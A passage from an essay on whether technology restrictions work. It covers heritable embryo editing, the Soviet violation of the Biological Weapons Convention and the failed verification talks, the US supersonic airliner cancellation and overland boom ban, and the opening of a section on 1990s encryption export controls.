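Egli's newer research supports the point about safety. His team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In some experiments the edit reached every cell. An early version of the study, which Zimmer covered in June 2026, found none of the extensive damage that CRISPR had caused. But the final paper in September reported that large pieces of chromosomes sometimes went missing, though less often than with CRISPR. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* adds that some embryos became mosaics and that high doses of some editors stopped embryos from developing. Egli concluded that the technique was not yet safe for clinical use.

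With results like these, the FDA would almost certainly have rejected any application it had been free to consider, so the budget rider has probably prevented very few pregnancies that ordinary drug regulation would have allowed. Its effect will grow if the technique becomes safer, because the FDA would then have to ignore applications it might otherwise approve.

Poor safety can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't stop He Jiankui, who used an older and cruder tool. Egli's team grew its edited embryos to the stage at which clinics can implant them, then stopped. A less careful group with the same equipment could have tried to start a pregnancy. Safety concerns also deter people partly through the rules, since the 2015 summit made safety a condition of proceeding and the Chinese court showed that ignoring such warnings could mean prison.

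The companies' behavior suggests that the rules constrain them. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the budget rider, and Preventive would have little reason to consider working in the Emirates if it could do the same work at home. The closures are harder to interpret. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the two companies that shut down blamed money problems and internal conflict, not the law. But investors may be reluctant to finance a product that nobody can legally sell.

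Demand for editing embryos is weak for preventing disease but could be strong for enhancement. Berry told the Berkeley audience that there was hardly any medical benefit and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. Editing can't provide them yet, because many genes influence intelligence and Egli thinks the limit may be three to five genes per embryo. So far, the rules have held back a product that few people need for medical reasons and that doesn't yet work for the enhancement its keenest supporters want.

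The Mechanize founders could accept all of this, because heritable editing offers no quick advantage. A country that edited its embryos would have to wait about two decades for the children to grow up.

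## Biological weapons

A government that expects a war might hope to benefit much sooner from biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops, than from edited embryos. In 1969 the United States gave up these weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history, so people on both sides of the argument about restraint can cite the treaty.

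### From banning use to banning possession

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which governments negotiated after the gas attacks of the First World War, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, point out that the protocol did not cover making, stockpiling or transferring the weapons and had no system for checking compliance. A government could therefore prepare for biological warfare without violating it. The Soviet program began in 1928. In 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, who ran the Soviet armed forces, said in a speech that his country honored the agreement but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against anyone who used them first. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, civilian leaders in the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion,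 because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

The United States started its own program during the Second World War. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the program had only just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when President Nixon ended it. On November 25, 1969, he announced that the country would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the formal record of the decision, officials also had to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and refer separately to a chemical warfare program, which continued, and a biological research program.

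The decision followed a six-month review by every relevant agency, which found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. They worked slowly and unreliably, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned for a ban, also warned the White House that an American program could encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In public, Nixon emphasized the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

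The main objection came from the military. Time's *Banning the Germs*, published the following week, reports that the Pentagon had insisted on developing these weapons to match the Soviet Union. This implied, without giving a date or a number, that the Soviets would keep their weapons and that Americans would be less safe without any.

Britain, which had already given up its own program, proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it began negotiating the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), they removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire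 or transfer biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The Soviet violation

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its leaders approved a massive expansion of their program. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the workforce at about 65,000. Nearly 40 of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian industry and also made ordinary medical and veterinary products. According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. In 1987, while negotiating cuts in nuclear weapons, Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar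 five-year plan for the program.

The outside world got its first good evidence by accident in April 1979, when people in the city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, put the number of deaths at at least 68. Soviet reports listed 66 deaths among 96 cases, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but the true number is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

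Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a leak from a military site in the city, and the CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence. He doubted the agencies' explanation, partly because their sources were mostly secondhand. In 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The team worked out where each victim had been when the outbreak began. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The agencies had been right about the leak, but it took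 15 years and a change of government to get evidence that convinced their best-known scientific critic.

By then the program was no longer secret. A senior Soviet scientist had defected to Britain in 1989, and American and British leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the program existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes other internal records that show Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up.

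Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and spoke about it publicly in May. He said the KGB's chairman had demanded the closure of the Sverdlovsk facilities after the accident, but the laboratories had moved to another region. In September 1992 Russia promised to let American and British inspectors into its military biological facilities. Its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Vladimir Putin's government later withdrew Yeltsin's admission and maintains that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

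### Who else continued

The Pentagon was right that the Soviet Union would keep its weapons, but the prediction fails as a general rule because the United States did end its own program. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence, which had strong reason to look for a hidden American program between 1971 and 1992, could never find one.

Nearly 190 countries now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. Historians usually list about twenty countries that have ever had an offensive program, though some of these cases are doubtful, and many of the programs ended before the convention took effect. As with nuclear weapons, most members never tried to build the weapons they renounced, so the convention deserves little credit for their restraint.

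Apart from the Soviet Union's, three efforts after 1972 are especially well documented.

| Who | Position under the treaty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991 | UN inspectors exposed the program after the Gulf War |
| South Africa | Member since 1975 | The apartheid government ran a small secret program from the 1980s and closed it in the early 1990s |
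| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect | Treaties bind only states | Its attempts at biological attacks failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead |

After the Soviet Union, South Africa is the clearest case of a member cheating. Its program was tiny compared with the Soviet one and aimed largely at killing opponents of apartheid. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The failure of its biological attacks weakens the idea that anyone who wants a biological weapon can easily get one, or at least that anyone could in the 1990s.

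Some programs may remain undiscovered. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea, both members of the treaty, of maintaining offensive programs in recent years. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the Defense Ministry kept Russia's three main military laboratories closed to outsiders, who therefore could not tell what was happening inside.

### What American restraint cost

For about twenty years the Soviet Union had a growing arsenal of biological weapons, which the United States had given up. It never used them against the United States or its allies. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Soviet military was preparing for a world war that never happened.

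Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to follow nuclear strikes on American cities with waves of disease that would kill the survivors. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners saw this possibility as an argument for the program. But Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets had a missile able to deliver biological weapons to the United States, and says Alaska was the only part of the country their aircraft could have reached. He concludes that the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe. So any danger that American restraint created fell mostly on other countries.

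An American biological arsenal would probably have done little to reduce that danger. In most of the wars in which Zilinskas thinks the Soviets might have used biological weapons, both sides would already have been using nuclear ones. The added threat of biological retaliation would hardly have deterred a Soviet leader who was willing to risk American nuclear retaliation. The Soviet arsenal could not deter anyone either, because it was secret.

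By renouncing its biological weapons before the treaty talks, the United States may have lost the chance to offer them up in exchange for inspections. The Soviets probably would not have accepted such a deal, though. They resisted intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War and did not accept them in a major nuclear treaty until 1987.

Nixon's decision and the treaty both allowed defensive research, such as work on vaccines and detectors, to continue, which critics could otherwise have feared losing. But by protecting medical and defensive work, the negotiators made cheating harder to prove, because defensive and offensive laboratories do many of the same things. Meselson's team estimated that the Sverdlovsk leak was small enough to have come from defensive research, while American intelligence analysts thought it was far too large for that.

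A more serious worry is that the treaty encouraged complacency. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack on their people, crops or livestock. Governments that believed everyone was complying had less reason to spend on defenses. But throughout the 1980s the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating, so it had reason to prepare even without knowing how large the Soviet program was.

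### Whether restraint made the danger worse

To argue that American restraint backfired, one has to show that it caused some of the Soviet expansion. The usual evidence is an American deception operation, which Garthoff (2000) suggests in *Polyakov's Run* may have inadvertently encouraged that expansion.

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Leitenberg says that the White House and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971 and that the operation ended by the middle of that year. A few months later, the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own biological weapons program.

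Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet program together, called the deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. Leitenberg later told Congress, based on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgments can be true if the deception made Soviet officials more confident in a choice they would have made anyway. There is no reference to the deception in the Central Committee documents that researchers have obtained, but these date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and Leitenberg says they don't show whether the deception affected Soviet policy.

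Even if the deception caused some of the expansion, it would be odd to blame Nixon's restraint. The false messages worked against his policy by presenting it to the Soviets as a lie. A better conclusion would be that a government shouldn't give up a weapon while secretly telling its rival that it hasn't.

The Soviets were also slow to believe the genuine evidence. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research center. The conversion had hardly begun, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans still had an offensive program and that the Soviet Union needed one too. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false, but that their agencies often exaggerated American capabilities to help generals get money for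 new weapons. If so, greater American openness might have made little difference, because the people who received the evidence had reasons not to pass it on.

Zilinskas's explanation of the expansion depends much less on American actions. For decades, Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind as a result. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up. He argued that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Former colleagues remember him saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program and needed to save it from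 officials who thought it useless.

Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons could have strengthened those Soviet officials' view that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. On this account, the renunciation gave the skeptics a good argument, but Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had more influence.

A continued American program would also have given the Soviets more to copy. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of research in the later Soviet program followed American work that was visible before 1969. The Soviets learned of some of that work from technical reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published. When the Americans stopped, the Soviets lost a source of ideas. Some supporters of slowing American AI expect the same to happen to China.

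The treaty did make cheating more attractive in one way, because if other countries obeyed it, the Soviet Union could have weapons that nobody else possessed or was prepared for. Zilinskas lists this hope of surprise among the reasons for the expansion. But secrecy also made the program less effective. Managers told scientists not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories, and few people knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. Very few senior officers knew about the program, so hardly anyone could plan how to use what it produced.

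The Soviet program could also have spread to other countries when the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of weapons scientists needed work. Leitenberg says virtually no such spread seems to have occurred. American and European aid helped convert the Biopreparat and agricultural facilities to legitimate research and business, and gave outsiders access to them. The aid is a good example of redirection, although it came two decades late and never reached the military laboratories.

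### How much the weapons were worth

Perhaps the United States could give up biological weapons so easily because they weren't very useful. Grunden and Tuovinen consider the Geneva Protocol a qualified success at best. They think deterrence, technical limits and the weapons' drawbacks may explain why countries haven't used them on a large scale. An army can't easily control where a disease goes, and has to wait days or weeks for it to take effect. Even Soviet commanders considered closing their program in the late 1960s.

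This explanation fits the American decision well. Nixon's advisers judged the weapons to be of little value before anyone knew how the treaty would turn out, so it isn't a later rationalization. It also makes the case a poor test of the Mechanize founders' rule that restrictions fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from adding biological weapons.

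But the weapons can't have been worthless, since the Pentagon defended them. Biopreparat's director said they cost a small fraction of what other weapons cost. They should appeal most to countries without nuclear weapons, and Iraq did build a program. Most such countries didn't, even though the equipment is much cheaper and more widely available than the equipment for a nuclear bomb.

The Soviet case is harder to interpret. If the weapons were of little use, 65,000 people spent years on them for no good military reason. Ovchinnikov's campaign suggests how this could happen. Scientists wanted laboratories, a general wanted to save his program, and Brezhnev left military decisions to the Defense Ministry. A country may therefore break a treaty to build a weapon it hardly needs, so self-interest can't be relied on to enforce an agreement. The Soviets also expected not to be caught, and for more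 than a decade nobody could prove they were cheating.

### The missing inspectors

In 1994, two years after Yeltsin's admission, the treaty's members agreed to negotiate a legally binding system for checking compliance. By 2001 they had a complete draft. Under it, each country would declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors could visit them, and a country that suspected another of cheating could request an investigation.

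The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the system wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defensive research. The first is a futility argument and the second a jeopardy argument. They are compatible, because inspectors could learn a company's secrets and still miss a hidden weapons laboratory. Other governments had reservations too, but the talks could not continue without the United States. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and a conference of the treaty's members adjourned without an agreement.

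The American doubts about inspections were reasonable. A biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory or a brewery from the outside, and Smithson says that even inside it can be hard to tell peaceful from military work. Biopreparat's commercial products would have given its managers a ready explanation for much of their equipment.

Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can succeed anyway. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered the program Iraq had tried hard to hide and forced the government to admit making biological weapons. Smithson thinks this disproves the conventional view that biological inspections can't work. But the Security Council had given the inspectors sweeping powers over a defeated country, and they still needed about four years to get the admission. The 2001 draft would have given inspectors far less power, and Russia's behavior in the 1990s shows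 how easily a nuclear-armed state can keep them out of its military laboratories.

Weaker inspections might still have helped. American analysts suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk by 1980 but couldn't prove it while the city was closed to foreigners. A right to investigate might have let them test the story about contaminated meat within months, and a Soviet refusal would itself have been suspicious. Inspectors would also have made a program of 40 to 50 sites riskier to run, even if they couldn't have found every site.

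The treaty's members are now trying again to strengthen it. A working group has spent four years on proposals in seven areas, including compliance and verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made progress in August on a system for reviewing new science, but members remained deeply divided over controls on transferring biological materials and technology. Some wanted easier access for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse risky transfers. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its report.

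When the group met again in December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a message that the convention had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years but still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making the weapons easier to develop. The group can only make recommendations, which the convention's members will consider at a conference in 2027. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any proposal to let inspectors in.

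## Civil supersonic flight

A supersonic airliner is much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, because people along its route can hear it. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American one, and in 1973 the government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Britain, France and the Soviet Union went ahead with theirs, as defenders of the American program had predicted, but found almost no buyers, which the defenders had not expected.

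### How a boom reaches the ground

An aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbances travel away as sound. If the aircraft flies faster than sound, it keeps overtaking them, and they pile up into shock waves, which are almost instant changes in pressure. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes to lift the ban, shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge on their way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. People hear the two as a loud crack or something like thunder.

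An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it flies faster than sound (Mach 1), not just when it first passes that speed. Its shock waves trail behind it in a cone, like the wake of a boat, and everyone the cone sweeps over hears a boom. People directly under an airliner flying at Mach 2 and 60,000 feet would hear the boom about a minute after the plane passed overhead. The affected strip of ground is roughly a mile wide for every thousand feet of altitude, so one flight from New York to Los Angeles at 60,000 feet would disturb an area about the size of Montana.

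Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, which is how much it raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Even a boom of 1.6 pounds raises the pressure by less than a tenth of one percent, but it startles people because the change is so sudden.

### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

President Kennedy announced the American program on June 5, 1963, the day after Pan American World Airways said it was taking options on six Concordes, the airliner Britain and France were developing together. Kennedy promised a better aircraft than any other country's, according to HistoryNet, and said in private that he would beat the French president, Charles de Gaulle. His public reason, according to *Advice and Dissent*, was to "maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft".

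The government then tested whether people would put up with the noise. From February to July 1964 it produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day, while interviewers questioned almost 3,000 residents three times. Borsky (1965) reported the results in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*.

| Period | Average boom under the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could learn to live with eight a day |
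|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 pounds per square foot | 37% | Over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

By the end, about a quarter of residents couldn't accept the booms, even though almost a third had personal or family ties to aviation and none of the booms came at night. Borsky emphasized the overwhelming majority who could accept them. Borsky thought people grew more annoyed mainly because the booms got stronger. That may be right, but the test can't separate the effect of stronger booms from the effect of living with the noise for longer.

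Fewer than 5 percent of residents complained to the authorities, though 70 percent didn't know where to complain. More than 40 percent believed the booms had damaged their homes, but engineers who had put instruments in test houses found no significant damage. Among people who thought the aircraft essential, local booms unavoidable and damage unlikely, 92 percent could still accept the booms at the end of the tests, compared with 57 percent of those who believed the opposite.

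### Congress ends the program

Boeing's final design, the 2707-300, would have carried up to 298 passengers at nearly 1,800 miles an hour. President Nixon approved the project in September 1969. According to American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*, he said of American air transport, "I want to continue to lead."

In *The SST and the Good Earth* (1970), William Magruder, who ran the program at the Department of Transportation, expected Boeing to sell about 500 of the aircraft. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Magruder (1971) predicted that supersonic airliners would carry 100 million people a year by 1985 and make almost three quarters of all intercontinental flights. He calculated that 423 of the Boeing aircraft could handle this traffic. Both forecasts assumed that the aircraft would never fly supersonically over land.

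The government was paying about four fifths of the development costs, and planned to get its money back through royalties by the time Boeing had sold 300 aircraft. By the end of March 1971 it had committed $864 million. The manufacturers and airlines had put in another $223 million.

In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 to cut off funding for the supersonic transport (SST). Negotiators for the two chambers agreed to keep the funding, as the House wanted, but the Senate rejected their compromise on December 29, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Temporary funding kept the program going until the spring. On March 18, 1971, the House reversed itself and rejected further funding by 215 votes to 204 (NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*). The Senate also rejected it six days later, by 51 to 46. Nixon lost the votes of 17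 Republican senators, more than a third of his party's total, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. When his administration tried to revive the program in May, the Senate refused by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

Congress had only ended a subsidy. Boeing was free to finish the aircraft with its own money, and it chose not to.

Two years later, the FAA prohibited all civil flight above Mach 1 over the United States, because researchers couldn't say how much boom people would tolerate and the agency had no good way to monitor or control booms. It said at the time that its concern was the noise, not the speed. A 1978 rule also barred airliners flying to American airports from making booms at sea that would reach the shore.

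### What the defenders predicted

Bell writes in *Congress and the Supersonic Transport, 1960-1971* that supporters had billed the program for over a decade as "a necessary and inevitable form of progress". Magruder made the usual inevitability argument that, without an American aircraft, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 would be the fastest airliners in the world, and "airlines will buy them and people will fly on them". Once foreign airlines had Concordes, he said, American ones would have to buy them too.

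He also gave figures, so his forecast is unusually easy to check. He predicted that if Concorde succeeded and Boeing built no competing aircraft, the United States would spend $7 billion importing 200 Concordes and lose $10.1 billion in exports, a total of $17.1 billion between 1978 and 1990 in 1967 dollars. He said other effects could bring the loss to almost $30 billion, and he warned that the American aerospace industry might not survive in its present form.

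| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Britain and France will put Concorde into service in 1974 | They did, in 1976 |
| The Tu-144 could enter airline service in 1972 or 1973 | It began carrying passengers in 1977 |
| The United States will import 200 Concordes | No American airline bought one |
| Demand for supersonic seats will far exceed the number of Concordes | The manufacturers couldn't sell all the aircraft they built |

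Magruder correctly predicted that others would build the aircraft, but almost none of the consequences he expected followed. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft, and 14 entered airline service. British Airways and Air France ordered nine of those and later took the other five for almost nothing because nobody else wanted them. Concorde flew until 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people.

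The Soviet airline, Aeroflot, did worse with the Tu-144. The plane flew before Concorde did, but one crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. Magruder had cited Soviet plans for a route through Delhi and Singapore to Tokyo, but Aeroflot carried passengers only between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. It ended that service after about seven months, shortly after a newer version of the plane crashed on a test flight.

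Better forecasts were available at the time. Magruder told the subcommittee that officials had based their 1969 trade estimates largely on cables from American embassies, which doubted that Concorde would ever be commercially viable. Most of the agencies involved changed their minds in 1970 because Concorde's test flights were going well. Those flights showed that the aircraft worked but did not address the embassies' doubts about whether it could make money.

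Magruder also claimed that Boeing's aircraft would have a 21 to 27 percent economic advantage over Concorde. But Concorde was not close to profitable, and it seems unlikely that airlines around the world would have bought hundreds of aircraft that were only about a quarter better than one they had refused.

### Boeing and the American lead

HistoryLink attributes 7,500 layoffs to the cancellation, which worsened a recession in Seattle. But by Magruder's own figures, Boeing's workforce had already fallen from 101,500 in mid-1968 to 55,000 by June 1970, while the government was still paying for the program. The cancellation therefore accounts for a fairly small part of Boeing's troubles.

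Defenders warned that the United States would lose its lead if it held back, much as American politicians now warn about China and AI. Airlines save on training and spare parts by buying from one manufacturer, so Magruder expected Concorde to draw them toward a family of European aircraft, including the twin-engine A300 and a short-range French jet called the Mercure.

The Mercure failed, with only ten sold to an airline. The A300 was the first product of Airbus, which overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003, so Magruder had identified the right competitor. But Airbus didn't win its customers through Concorde. British Airways, one of the two airlines that flew Concorde, mostly bought Boeings for the rest of its fleet until the late 1990s. Airbus caught up by making ordinary subsonic airliners that were cheap to run.

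An American supersonic airliner might conceivably have held Airbus back. It might also have ruined Boeing, which was already deep in debt from developing the 747, a subsonic jumbo jet that entered service in January 1970. Producing the supersonic aircraft would have cost far more than building the two prototypes.

The 747 is the best evidence of redirection. Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over the passengers, so it designed the 747 so that airlines could turn it into a freighter, with the cockpit above the main deck to leave room for a cargo door in the nose. Magruder calculated that it would take about 720 extra 747s to do the work of 423 supersonic Boeings. Boeing eventually built more than 1,500 747s. Air travel grew by becoming cheaper, and airliners today fly at about the same speed as in 1970.

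The vote and the ban only partly explain this. The 747 was flying before either of them, and airlines would probably have preferred it anyway. The vote mainly saved the government from paying for an aircraft that would have had to compete with the 747.

### Fuel, operating costs and the ban

Concorde needed roughly a ton of fuel (about 300 gallons) per seat to cross the Atlantic, about four times as much as a 747. At the early 1973 price of 12 cents a gallon, the extra fuel cost about $27 a seat each way. By 1981, when the price was around a dollar a gallon, it cost about $225. Magruder had thought Concorde could earn a healthy profit at 15 percent above the economy fare. In service, its tickets cost more than first class on other aircraft.

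The American forecasts already assumed no supersonic flights over land, so the ban can't explain their collapse. The oil crisis can't explain the first cancellations either, because Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, well before oil prices jumped that autumn. The ban took effect a few months after those cancellations, but the airlines could see it coming, and it may have influenced them.

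The Soviet Union is the closest example of a country without the ban. Aeroflot's Tu-144 route ran over land, and the Soviet government didn't need the public's permission to make noise. The aircraft still failed, because it was unreliable and burned even more fuel than Concorde. The comparison is rough, since Aeroflot wasn't trying to make a profit in an open market and a better aircraft might have done better.

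Overland routes would have helped Concorde. British Airways made an operating profit with it in the 1980s by charging wealthy passengers high fares, after the government had absorbed the development costs. Flights between New York and California might have attracted similar customers, and selling more aircraft would have spread out the development costs. The ban therefore probably shrank an already small market, but it is much less likely to have stopped supersonic travel from becoming common.

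### The case that the ban held back quieter aircraft

The ban may have done more harm to aircraft that nobody had designed yet. It limited speed instead of noise, so a supersonic airliner that people on the ground couldn't hear would have been banned over land, just as Concorde was. Companies had little reason to pay for quiet designs that they couldn't use, and without such designs the FAA had little evidence for setting a noise limit.

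The history fits this argument quite well. By the early 1970s, researchers had worked out in theory how to soften a sonic boom by changing an aircraft's shape. NASA and Northrop Grumman first demonstrated this in flight in 2003, with a modified fighter that reduced the boom by about a third. NASA's purpose-built quiet aircraft, the X-59, first broke the sound barrier on June 5, 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). The FAA asked for information on noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed takeoff and landing limits in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research.

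But the ban never stopped anyone from doing the research. It applied only to civil aircraft, so NASA could have built something like the X-59 decades earlier if Congress had paid for it. Companies could get special authorization for test flights, but only for a single aircraft in a limited area. They could also have sold a new supersonic airliner for ocean routes without a rule change, but nobody did after Concorde. Designers also needed computers that could simulate the airflow around a whole aircraft, which they didn't have in 1973.

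A delay of ten or twenty years seems plausible, but fifty is probably too many. The speed limit was reasonable when nobody knew what noise limit would protect people. It was harder to defend after 2003, when the FAA could have started offering manufacturers a noise target.

### Lifting the ban

President Trump's order of June 6, 2025 gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The FAA published its proposal on July 2, 2026, nearly 13 months after the order, and took comments until August 17, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). The FAA does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December, so the ban still stands. The House has passed a bill to lift it, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). Congress was still considering the bill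 in August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

The proposal would let an airline fly faster than sound over land if it showed the FAA that the overpressure on the ground would never exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a fifteenth of the average in the last weeks of the Oklahoma City test. The FAA chose the figure partly from NASA flights in which the only sound was a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise.

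Pilots can meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising altitude, so shock waves bend upward as they descend. If the aircraft is flying only slightly faster than sound, the shock waves turn back up before reaching the ground. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that wants to build a new airliner, demonstrated this with a small test jet on February 10, 2025.

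The technique also limits how much time passengers can save. In calm, average conditions it works up to about Mach 1.15, or 760 miles an hour, compared with about 560 for an ordinary airliner. That would save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles. The crew would need equipment to track the weather along the whole route, because wind and temperature change how the shock waves bend.

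The X-59 instead has a long, thin shape that should turn the boom into a soft thump at much higher speeds. On June 12, 2026, it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA designed it for (Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026)). NASA plans to fly it over American communities and ask people what they heard, much as interviewers did in Oklahoma City. The FAA's proposal wouldn't yet allow airlines to use this approach if the thump exceeded 0.11 pounds, because the agency wants more research. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, doesn't expect to finish its standard for quiet booms until 2031.

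The FAA doesn't expect this rule alone to lead any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new supersonic airliner. The agency still has to set noise limits for takeoff and landing, and Trump's order gives it until June 2027 to finish them.

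## Restrictions that failed, backfired or cost too much

The American restrictions on supersonic airliners suppressed little demand, because hardly any airline wanted one. Opponents of regulation have better examples of restrictions that failed, backfired or cost too much. Strong encryption spread around the world in the 1990s while the United States tried to limit its export. From 1999, American export controls on satellites gave European manufacturers a selling point over their American competitors. When Germany closed its reactors after 2011, coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

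### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Keys are strings of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The American government's standard at the time, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys. Doubling the length to 112 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by about 72 quadrillion.

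Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the government restricted exports because strong encryption could hide messages from American intelligence agencies. Under rules from 1996, companies could export products of any strength, after a review, if the products included a way to recover the key. For two years they could also export products without key recovery, with keys of up to 56 bits. Officials hoped the export rules would also influence what Americans used, because most companies didn't want to make separate versions for home and export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

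Software companies objected that the export controls on encryption helped foreign competitors. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government, came closer to arguing inevitability. It called widespread use of encryption "inevitable in the long run" but gave no date, and it recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them.

Software was hard to keep in the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's code in books, which the export rules didn't restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

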